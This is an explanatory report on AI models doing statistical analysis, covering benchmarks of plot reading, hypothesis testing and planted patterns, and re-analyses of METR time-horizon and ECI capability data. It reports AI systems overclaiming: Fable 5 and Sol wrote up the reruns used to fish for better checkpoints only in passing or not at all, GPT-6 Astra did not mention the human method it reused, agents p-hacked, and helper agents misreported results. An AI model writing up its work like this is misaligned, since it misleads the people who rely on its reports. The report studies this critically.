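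Newer models do much better on the mocked samples. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 9% in March 2025 to 33% in December and 73% in June 2026. If the set still has 11 samples run three times each, 73% is 24 correct answers out of 33, so small differences between models mean little. The top model, Claude Fable 5, was probably better than its score, because most of its failures came on samples where a biology safety filter had passed the request to an older model.

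This kind of mistake matters because researchers rarely question a result they expected. Suppose an evaluator expects success to fall as tasks get longer, but a faulty merge has reversed the task-length column. The plot would show success rising, which should expose the fault. If the model describes a fall instead, the evaluator has no reason to look for the fault.

### Faults that only a careful analyst would notice

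Posit (2026) found that the old trick no longer fooled current models, even in longer and messier sessions, so it built a harder test, bluffbench2. In this test, a model works through a few ordinary requests and then makes a plot containing a subtle fault that could occur in real data. For example, the cholesterol values from one hospital site might lie exactly on a straight line because someone filled in missing measurements with a formula. Other samples contain readings from stuck sensors, swapped columns or mixed units. The model gets a full point for mentioning the fault unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only when asked what it sees.

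Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the best score, 16%. When Posit made the faults slightly more obvious, models usually pointed them out. Posit therefore thinks the models can't detect the subtle versions, rather than detecting them and not reporting them. Models were also much less likely to notice a fault when they had added a fitted line to the plot, which they sometimes did without being asked.

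Posit's staff expect an attentive human analyst to do well on bluffbench2, but they have not measured this. The test does show that a model that scores 73% on bluffbench can still miss a small data fault.

### Searching data that contain nothing

A model can also report a pattern that isn't there. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski generated a table of random noise, with five demographic characteristics and six behaviours for 100 people, and asked Claude Code whether it contained any interesting patterns. The right answer was that it contained no real patterns, but Claude Code reported that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities (correlation −0.23, p = 0.019).

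The p-value of 0.019 applies to a single pair of variables chosen in advance, but an analyst who searches a table tests many pairs. Ten variables make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and if none are related, each still has a 5% chance of reaching p < 0.05. The expected number of false findings is 45 × 0.05, or about two. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90

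Kucharski's 11 variables make 55 pairs, which raises the chance to 94%.

Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many things Claude Code had compared. Claude Code had not corrected for this, but it now counted about 25 tests and applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The corrected p-value was 25 × 0.019 = 0.475, and Claude Code withdrew the finding.

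A new session on the same data gave different findings with equal confidence. It reported that women took part in twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. This result would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 55 tests, which would raise the p-value only to 0.0055. Yet in the first session, the model had reported that the education result was the strongest in the data, after supposedly checking every correlation and group comparison. The first session may have skipped this comparison, or one of the sessions may have miscalculated or used an unsuitable test. Kucharski doesn't explain the discrepancy, but if either p-value was wrong, correcting for multiple tests would not fix it.

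In the second session, the AI analyst also reported that the link between screen time and daily steps reverses with age, and suggested that this had implications for public health messages. The correlations were −0.26 for the youngest group and +0.17 for the oldest. If the four age groups were equal in size, each had 25 people, and neither correlation was significant, because significance at that size requires a correlation of about 0.40 in either direction.

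Two sessions on one table can't show how often this happens, but it may be common. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites two studies in which automated research systems frequently p-hacked without anyone telling them to, meaning that they tried different analyses until one gave a significant result.

### Patterns planted in real tables

Tests on random noise show only whether a model invents patterns. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find real ones, by planting patterns in public datasets on subjects such as house prices and bicycle hire. For example, it might change the outcome column so that the outcome peaks at a middle value of one variable. A program checks that the pattern is detectable and unambiguous in the altered data, then calculates the reference answer. A model can't get the answer by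 remembering the original dataset.

Six models answered 140 questions each, using Python. Some questions concerned data quality, such as which column marks the corrupted rows. Others asked how a variable affects the outcome. These are the percentages correct:

| Model | Data quality | Effects of variables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5 | 51.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5 | 45.3 |
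| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9 | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2 | 29.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6 | 18.8 |
| All | 83.8 | 41.9 |

Questions about effects are harder partly because the model has to decide which variables to examine and how. Models answered 51.0% of these questions correctly when the question used statistical terms, but only 32.8% when it described the same problem in business language. An evaluator's loose question, such as "what drives the failures?", is like the business-language version.

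Giving the models precomputed statistics and fitted effects raised their score on these questions from 41.9% to 68.0%. The gain may not be as large on other data, because the method that produced the fitted effects looks for the influence of single variables and pairs of variables, the same kinds of effect that Jia and colleagues had planted.

### Choosing the right test, three times over

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces another benchmark, P-Bench, with 425 tasks based on published research and statistics teaching materials. In each task, the model gets a dataset and a hypothesis, and must choose and run a statistical test, then report a p-value and a conclusion. The reference answer comes from running the original analysis, and experts checked every task. The hard tasks need more specialised methods or contain deliberately added data problems.

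In one task, GPT-5.4 had to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme points made a straight-line regression highly significant. GPT-5.4 identified these outliers but used the regression anyway and reported a relationship. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant relationship.

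The stricter score also requires a p-value close to the reference. If the reference is 0.04, for example, the model's p-value has to be between about 0.011 and 0.05. Each model attempted each task three times:

| Model and tasks | Right conclusion, average run | Right conclusion, at least one run | Close p-value too, average run | Close p-value too, at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, easy | 92.9% | 95.6% | 64.7% | 73.4% |
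| GPT-5.4, hard | 58.3% | 68.0% | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, easy | 70.9% | 93.1% | 54.2% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, hard | 46.8% | 69.7% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

On hard tasks, GPT-5.4 chose the correct conclusion, significant or not significant, 58.3% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Repeating the analysis helps with some errors much more than others. If each of GPT-5.4's three attempts at every hard task had an independent 58.3% chance of success, it would succeed at least once on 93% of those tasks. The actual figure was 68.0%, so it got about a third of the hard tasks wrong all three times. DeepSeek's failures on easy tasks look far more random, since it succeeded at least once on 93.1% of them. If GPT-5.4 reaches the same conclusion in three runs on a hard problem, that conclusion may still be wrong.

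The strict scores probably understate how capable the models are. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a question may have several defensible methods, and a model that chooses a different one from the reference analysis can miss the reference p-value. GPT-5.4 also dates from March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Scores were low at the start of 2026 on BixBench, a benchmark of computational analyses in biology. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) reports 22.9% for GPT-5 on the benchmark's open-ended questions and 48.8% for the paper's own system.

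SleuthBench and P-Bench score a model's answers but not its confidence in them. There is less evidence on stated confidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report from their earlier tests that models remain poor at telling their successes from their failures, even as they succeed more often.

### Write-ups that claim too much

Longer research projects may have no single right answer, but an AI's results can be compared with human work on the same question. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better training method for language models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen.

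On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, so chance alone could produce a higher score. The best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical run, even if the method does nothing. This is the multiple-testing problem again, but here the models recognised it. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing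 work behind them. Most individual statements were accurate, so a reader would have had to check the experiments to discover the problem.

Kirgis and colleagues found a different kind of overclaiming. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original authors then graded the results as conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

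The agents had not hidden failures or invented successes to make their papers more appealing. They dropped their more marketable claims when early experiments failed, but then drew negative conclusions that were too broad. One agent tried a handful of ways to detect changed data from a model's internal workings and, when they failed, concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had also objected that six failed statistics did not prove there was no advantage. The agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

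A rerun of that project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures. The evidence is limited because it covers only two research questions, and the graders had already chosen their own approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews, and the logs for one project, so that others can check their interpretation.

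### Which errors have shrunk

Coding errors seem to have decreased most. Before the two research projects began, nearly all the collaborators surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except a bug in the software that controlled them. Invented results still appeared, as they had in the 2025 models that Bertran and colleagues audited. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five.

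P-Bench shows which errors remain when the code works, though only for small models. Miao and colleagues examined one attempt at each of the 425 tasks before and after training a model specifically for hypothesis testing. Operational failures, such as not completing the analysis, fell from 185 to 36. Of the 213 tasks the trained model still failed on the strict score, 78 involved a badly specified analysis, 65 involved mishandled data problems, and none failed because of arithmetic alone.

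It is harder to say how quickly statistical judgement is improving, because bluffbench is the only one of these tests with scores over more than a year, and it mainly measures how models read plots. Progress on one skill doesn't guarantee progress on another. Fable 5 had the best bluffbench score but was well behind GPT-5.6 Sol at finding planted effects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on a broader set of its own work tasks, which include planning research.

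There is little sign that overclaiming has declined. When Epoch gave its training problem to the newer GPT-6 Astra, the model got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had evidently learned about in training. Its write-up did not mention that method. Better statistical knowledge may not fix overclaiming, because in several of these tests the model had already identified the problem. GPT-5.4 had noticed the outliers and Fable 5 had described its reruns as fishing, but neither model changed the conclusion it reported.

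## The re-analysis of METR's time-horizon data

Unlike the tests in the last section, most real evaluation data have no answer key, so a mistake is found only if someone else redoes the work. METR publishes much of the data behind its time horizons, and several people have re-analysed it. For one re-analysis, in February 2026, AI tools chose part of the statistical model. People who knew METR's data well then questioned the results in public.

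### METR's curve

To estimate a time horizon, METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. The expanded suite METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest take people about 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

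Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In METR's model, the probability of success at a task of length t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since setting t equal to h gives one half. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For 80% success, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

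Suppose h is 720 minutes, about what METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon is about 99 minutes with a slope of 0.7 and 180 minutes with a slope of 1.0, almost twice as long, even though both curves have the same 50% horizon.

The slope in turn depends a lot on easy tasks. For a 15-minute task, the steeper curve predicts 98% success and the shallower one 94%, so a few unexpected failures on short tasks can lower the 80% horizon a lot. Thomas Kwa, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that the 80% figure had been "kind of an afterthought". He also pointed out that it isn't a separate measurement, because the same two fitted numbers produce both horizons.

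The last step is to plot the 50% horizons on a logarithmic scale against the AI models' release dates and fit a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time, which most forecasts use.

### Moss's item response model

METR's formula describes a task only by its length. Jonas Moss (2026) objected in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Tasks of similar length plainly differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

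Moss used an item response model, a standard tool for marking exams. Adding up right answers is unfair if some students got harder questions than others, so the statistician estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Stan's *Item-response theory models*, part of the manual for the software that Moss used, lists the usual ingredients: an ability for each student, a difficulty for each question and, in fuller versions, a discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. (The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on the same theory.) The equation is

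log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. Moss assumed that a task's average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time, and gave each task a random deviation from that line.

Tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor was about 23.

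The analysis was Bayesian, so it began with a probability distribution, called a prior, for each unknown quantity and updated it with the data. Codex and Claude Code chose all the priors. Moss disclosed this, judged that the priors looked "reasonable enough", and published the code.

### Four growth curves and one set of data

Moss fitted four models of how ability grows over time. In the linear model, ability rises at a constant rate, so the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic model lets growth accelerate, the power-law model lets it speed up or slow down, and in the saturating model ability levels off.

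All four fitted equally well. Their errors in predicting success were nearly identical, and their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. The forecasts were another matter. These are the average dates at which the 50% horizon reaches two thresholds, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals):

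| Growth curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power-law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Under the linear version, the horizon doubled every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate for the same period.

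This part of the re-analysis has held up fairly well. METR replied that results went back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the four curves would probably fit those badly. Moss added the older results, and the four versions still scored within about three points of one another. The older data showed a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss had wanted to try a bent line but thought it would take too much computing time.

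Tomas Korenblit, a data-science undergraduate, later fitted a bent line to the data. The bend came in early 2024, and growth was more than seven times as steep after it. But the bent line fitted hardly better than a straight one, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win". The data show that time horizons have grown very fast, but they are compatible with quite different paths for future growth.

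### Typical and marginal success

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. This claim depends on distinguishing two meanings of "succeeds 80% of the time".

Suppose three equally common tasks each last an hour, and an AI model solves the easy one 98% of the time, the middle one 80% and the hard one 30%. Typical success is the rate on the task of average difficulty, which is 80%. Marginal success is the chance of solving a task picked at random from the three, which is (98 + 80 + 30) / 3, or about 69%. The 80% horizon is therefore an hour by the typical definition but must be shorter by the marginal one, because the model's average success on hour-long tasks is below 80%.

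The two differ because a success rate can't go above 100%. Being easier than the middle task raises the first task's success rate by only 18 points, while being harder lowers the third's by 50. A rate of 50% can rise as far as it can fall. A weaker AI model that solves the middle task half the time would solve the easy one about 92% of the time and the hard one about 10%, so the average would still be close to 50%. The distinction therefore hardly affects the 50% horizon.

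Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the useful one. This seems right for anyone who wants to give an AI an ordinary task without first finding out how hard it is for the AI. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. For the best AI models at the end of 2025, the marginal horizon was about six minutes, which Moss admitted sounded short.

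Even if a tenfold cut to the time horizons were correct, it would delay forecasts by only about 14 months, since making it up takes a little over three doublings at 4.3 months each. In Moss's own figures, the delay is about 0.9 years for the accelerating curves and 1.7 years for the linear one.

### Where the re-analysis ran into trouble

Moss had described METR's 80% horizon as roughly the typical kind. METR replied, apparently through Kwa, that its method is closer to the marginal kind. METR fits the curve to every attempt at every task, without calculating an average difficulty for each length, so the data include both the hour-long tasks that an AI model always fails and those it always solves.

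In the three-task example, a curve fitted to all the attempts passes near 69% at one hour, not 80%. Variation in difficulty makes the fitted curve shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon without a separate averaging step. The curve may not have quite the right shape, but it accounts for the hard tasks.

Moss accepted that the post had described METR's method wrongly, but maintained that the method was not truly marginal either. The post's summary still says that METR's horizons reflect a task of typical difficulty, and its title still says that the 80% horizons are "an order of magnitude off". Someone who reads the post but not the comments would not learn that Moss had withdrawn a claim it still makes.

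Withdrawing the description left the numbers unexplained. If METR's method is nearly marginal, its 80% horizon should be close to Moss's marginal one. But for Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while Moss had about 5 minutes for the marginal horizon and 110 for the typical one.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had separately built a Bayesian version of the time-horizon model. He agreed with Moss that the marginal definition was right and had used it himself. But his 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were about a tenth of METR's. Barry first wrote that his estimates were half of METR's, then corrected this when another commenter noticed that his plot showed the opposite.

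Barry suspected that the difference came from the tasks that nobody had finished under timed conditions. METR's data file marks each human time as either a "baseline", meaning that someone completed the task, or an "estimate". Barry recalled hearing that, on a set of tasks that had both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss's model treated both kinds as exact. If an expert guessed two hours for a task that takes twenty minutes, the task would look remarkably easy for its length. Errors like this make the tasks look more varied than they are, which shortens the marginal horizon. Barry had treated the two kinds separately and used only tasks with measured times to calculate the horizons.

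Moss had not looked into how METR obtained the times, and agreed that this would explain a difference. The post had warned that treating human times as known "could be a big deal". Moss said they were treated that way because of a lack of access to the raw data, but according to Korenblit, the same public repository already contained the timings of individual attempts.

This explanation is plausible, but it can't account for the whole gap. Moss estimated that one standard deviation of difficulty corresponds to a factor of 4.7 in time. If the deviations follow a bell curve, 80% of tasks are less than 3.7 times as hard as the typical task of their length. An AI model that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it would then have a marginal 80% horizon 3.7 times shorter than its typical one. The two horizons would be closer for a model whose success falls off gradually. Moss's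 typical horizon of 110 minutes for Opus 4.5 should therefore correspond to a marginal one of at least 30 minutes, even with the noisy estimates left in, which is not far from METR's 42.

Something else must have lowered the figure to 5. Averaging over differences in discrimination as well as difficulty would lower it further, although the post attributes the gap to difficulty alone. The calculation may also contain a mistake. METR replied that its staff weren't sure why the marginal horizon was so low, and the comments don't resolve the question.

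### METR's own mistake

While this argument was going on, METR corrected an error of its own in its published horizons on 3 March 2026. Barry explained the error in a note for METR later that month.

METR's program was supposed to find the h and β that best fitted each AI model's results. It also included a penalty that grew with the square of β, which reduced the slope and made the fit slightly worse, so every curve was a little too shallow. Statisticians often add such penalties to stop noisy data from producing extreme values, but Barry saw no good reason to pull this slope towards zero.

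A curve that is too shallow inflates the 50% horizons of strong AI models and tends to lower those of weak ones. A strong model's horizon is near the end of the task suite, so nearly all the data lie on the part of the curve where the model usually succeeds. A flatter curve through those points falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The penalty had also generally lowered 80% horizons.

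The error was well within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. But it favoured the newest AI models over older ones, so it would have made progress look slightly faster than it was.

### How far reasonable choices move the result

Barry then tested which other choices mattered, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6 because it was nearest the end of the suite and therefore most sensitive to them. In one experiment he changed the data instead of the method, marking every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This could only raise Opus 4.6's success rate, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

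The logistic curve causes this odd result because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Even a few careless failures there make a steep curve fit poorly, so the fitted curve becomes flatter along its whole length. Without those failures, the curve can be steep, and it then crosses 50% at a shorter task length and 80% at a longer one.

These are some of the estimates for Opus 4.6 from the same note:

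| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| The same slope for every AI model | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Corrected for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, and corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Barry corrected for noise by adding extra random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. He warned against relying on the exact figures, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes more than doubled the horizon and sometimes left it unchanged. The private-task figure also calls for caution. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on a few public optimisation tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thought the scores looked legitimate. There are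 so few long tasks that a handful can move the horizon by hours.

Sharing one slope across all AI models gave the best predictions for task families that Barry had left out of the fitting. METR gives each model its own slope, which adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

Barry's alternative curves mostly lowered recent 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and often raised 80% horizons, by up to 100%. He thought that allowing for noise in the human times should also raise 80% horizons, by perhaps 20%. Moss's result was a tenfold reduction, an outlier compared with a dozen other ways of fitting the same data.

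### Two later re-analyses

The strongest evidence that Moss's 80% result was wrong comes from a test that Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, published in October 2026. They explicitly define the time horizon as a marginal quantity, the length at which an AI model succeeds at a given share of randomly drawn tasks. Their preferred statistical model, which follows the approach Moss recommended, is also an item response model in which tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and it averages over those differences. For the strongest AI models, the resulting success curves nearly coincide with a plain logistic curve that uses a shared slope. If averaging over difficulty cut the 80% horizon tenfold, the curves would be far apart.

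METR's formula assumes a straight-line relation between human time and difficulty, and Moss had seen little curvature in it. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the relation from the data, the line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for an AI, however long they take a person. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller advance than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

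The flat stretch mainly changes the horizons of AI models from the GPT-4 era and moves some of them outside METR's original 95% intervals. The new estimates did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian calculated on task families left out of the fitting. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The other re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), addressed Moss's worry about the human times by carrying their uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, and the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, so random error in the times mattered less than Moss had feared.

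Systematic error is more serious. For example, METR ignores failed human attempts. Counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because when a person gives up after five hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two professionals would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Such errors do not change the doubling time if they affect all tasks by the same factor. If every true time were twice the recorded one, every horizon would double, and the line through them would keep its slope. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would change the slope. This is a real possibility, since Barry said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had been completed by a person. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long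 tasks look shorter than they are. Every analysis described here used METR's task lengths, so their agreement about the doubling time is not evidence against such an error.

### What the AI tools did

Nobody has traced an error in these re-analyses to the AI tools, and the documented mistakes were human. Moss misdescribed METR's method and apparently overlooked data that were already public. METR published horizons that included an unwanted penalty, and Barry misstated the direction of his own result in a comment.

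Letting Codex and Claude Code choose the priors was still a risk. Moss did not rerun the analysis with different priors, reasoning that there was plenty of data and the choice probably wouldn't matter much. That is a fair assumption about the difficulty of a task that many AI models have attempted, but a poor one about the shape of future growth. When Moss tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, the estimated date hardly moved from its prior, so a forecast based on it would have reflected little more than that prior.

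Moss's post suggested trying a Weibull distribution for the spread of human completion times, partly because it is easier to justify in theory. This human choice turned out badly when Korenblit tested it. The Weibull fitted worse than the usual log-normal distribution because real times have a long tail of very slow attempts, which the Weibull doesn't allow for.

ErnestScribbler relied on AI more heavily than Moss did, and disclosed that AI wrote practically all the code and helped think up the analyses. ErnestScribbler's doubling time agrees with Moss's and METR's, which is some reassurance that the code works. It is less reassurance about the 28% to 47% increase from failed attempts, because none of the others calculated that figure and it depends on one person's AI-written code until someone repeats the calculation.

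### METR's method since then

METR's published method changed less in 2026 than these criticisms might suggest, and METR still fitted a separate logistic curve to each AI model after the March correction. A shortage of hard tasks was the more pressing problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated", and in May METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

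On 20 November 2026 METR published a new set of measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes diagnostics for the time horizon and another modelling method, called MCI. The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful.

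Strong AI models have to fail some tasks for the curve to locate their 50% point, and longer tasks make failures more likely. But it is expensive to have people complete longer tasks, so more of the human times are likely to be estimates. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty might not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, and a statistical model that assumes a straight line would not reveal this.

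## Shorter cases of AI-assisted analysis of capability data

When a test suite runs short of hard tasks, researchers can combine the results of many benchmarks into a single score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does. In April 2026, Anthropic's version of the index suggested that its models had begun to improve faster, and several people used AI tools to check or extend that result. Most of these analyses were a single chart or calculation posted online.

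### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI is an item response model like the one Moss used, except that the "questions" are whole benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each AI model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Epoch estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they took.

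The fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and the highest possible score counts as one. For example, about 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three lower tiers had errors, so a model could get at most 57% right. A raw score of 40% therefore becomes about 70%. Epoch uses each model's best result on each benchmark and leaves out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

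The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero point or its units. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A rise of 15 points a year means little by itself, but a rise of 30 is twice as fast.

### Why Anthropic's scores don't belong on the public scale

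Anthropic introduced its version, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic combined Epoch's public data with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It warned that few models and benchmarks link the two datasets, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that benchmarks only roughly measure the same ability. A single general dimension accounts for about half the variation in benchmark scores. A second, much weaker dimension separates models that are good at operating computers from models that are good at vision and hard mathematics, and the five models at the computer-operating end were all Claude models. An index with more agent tasks will therefore rank Claude higher. A straight line through the models that appear on two indices could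 convert one scale to the other if every benchmark measured the same ability, but it can't remove this difference.

Anthropic also made a simpler mistake. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, points out that two models are called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Anthropic set the October 2024 one to 130 instead of the June original. On Epoch AI's public scale, the October model scores 134.29. If Anthropic also kept GPT-5 at 150, the mistake stretched a gap of about 16 points to 20, and a model that should have scored 158.6 would have appeared at 161. The stretch is the same for every period, so it would not have changed the ratio between two rates of progress. Anthropic corrected the scale in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7.

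### A speed-up of 1.86 or 4.28 times

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted its best models' scores against their release dates and fitted two straight lines, with a break at a chosen model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the jump, gives the slopes for two of the three breaks that Anthropic tried:

| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
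|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The second speed-up depends on one new model, Mythos Preview, which is the only one after Opus 4.6. The two announcements were 61 days apart, about a sixth of a year, so each extra point in Mythos Preview's score adds about six points a year to the slope and nearly 0.4 to the speed-up. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score a month later, the speed-up would have been about 2.9.

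The score was also uncertain because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to pin down Mythos Preview's capability. Anthropic called the error bars "quite large". It calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks are included, but not how much it would change with a different collection. Anthropic said benchmark selection was its greatest source of uncertainty, and that it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

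The blog post's author read scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off the chart. That is eight points in 61 days, or 48 points a year, which gives a speed-up of about three, not 4.28. The author suspected a misreading, but the fitting method could also explain the difference. If the two lines have to meet at the break and Opus 4.6 scored above the first line, the second line starts below Opus 4.6's score and must be steeper.

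Forecasts depend heavily on which of these numbers is used. The blog post used the 4.28 figure to predict that the 50% time horizon would rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. The statistical consultant instead related the scores of earlier models directly to their time horizons and predicted 40 hours. A rough check supports the lower forecast: when Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so eight points would be 1.6 doublings, which gives 36 hours. METR's longest task at the time took people 30 hours, so its tests could not show which forecast was right.

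Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored about where the old trend predicted. Adding it to the data would not have lowered the slope, because Anthropic's method counts only models that set a new record. That makes sense for tracking the best model available, but it means weaker releases can't count against an apparent acceleration. The result also depends on the choice of breakpoint. In one of the models Epoch AI fitted to test for acceleration, a statistical criterion determines whether and where the trend bends.

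### Naam's conversion with Claude Opus

The technology writer Ramez Naam used Claude Opus to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale so that they could be compared with those of other companies' models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Naam found Mythos Preview broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the industry. Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's on this measure, and Mythos Preview put them narrowly ahead.

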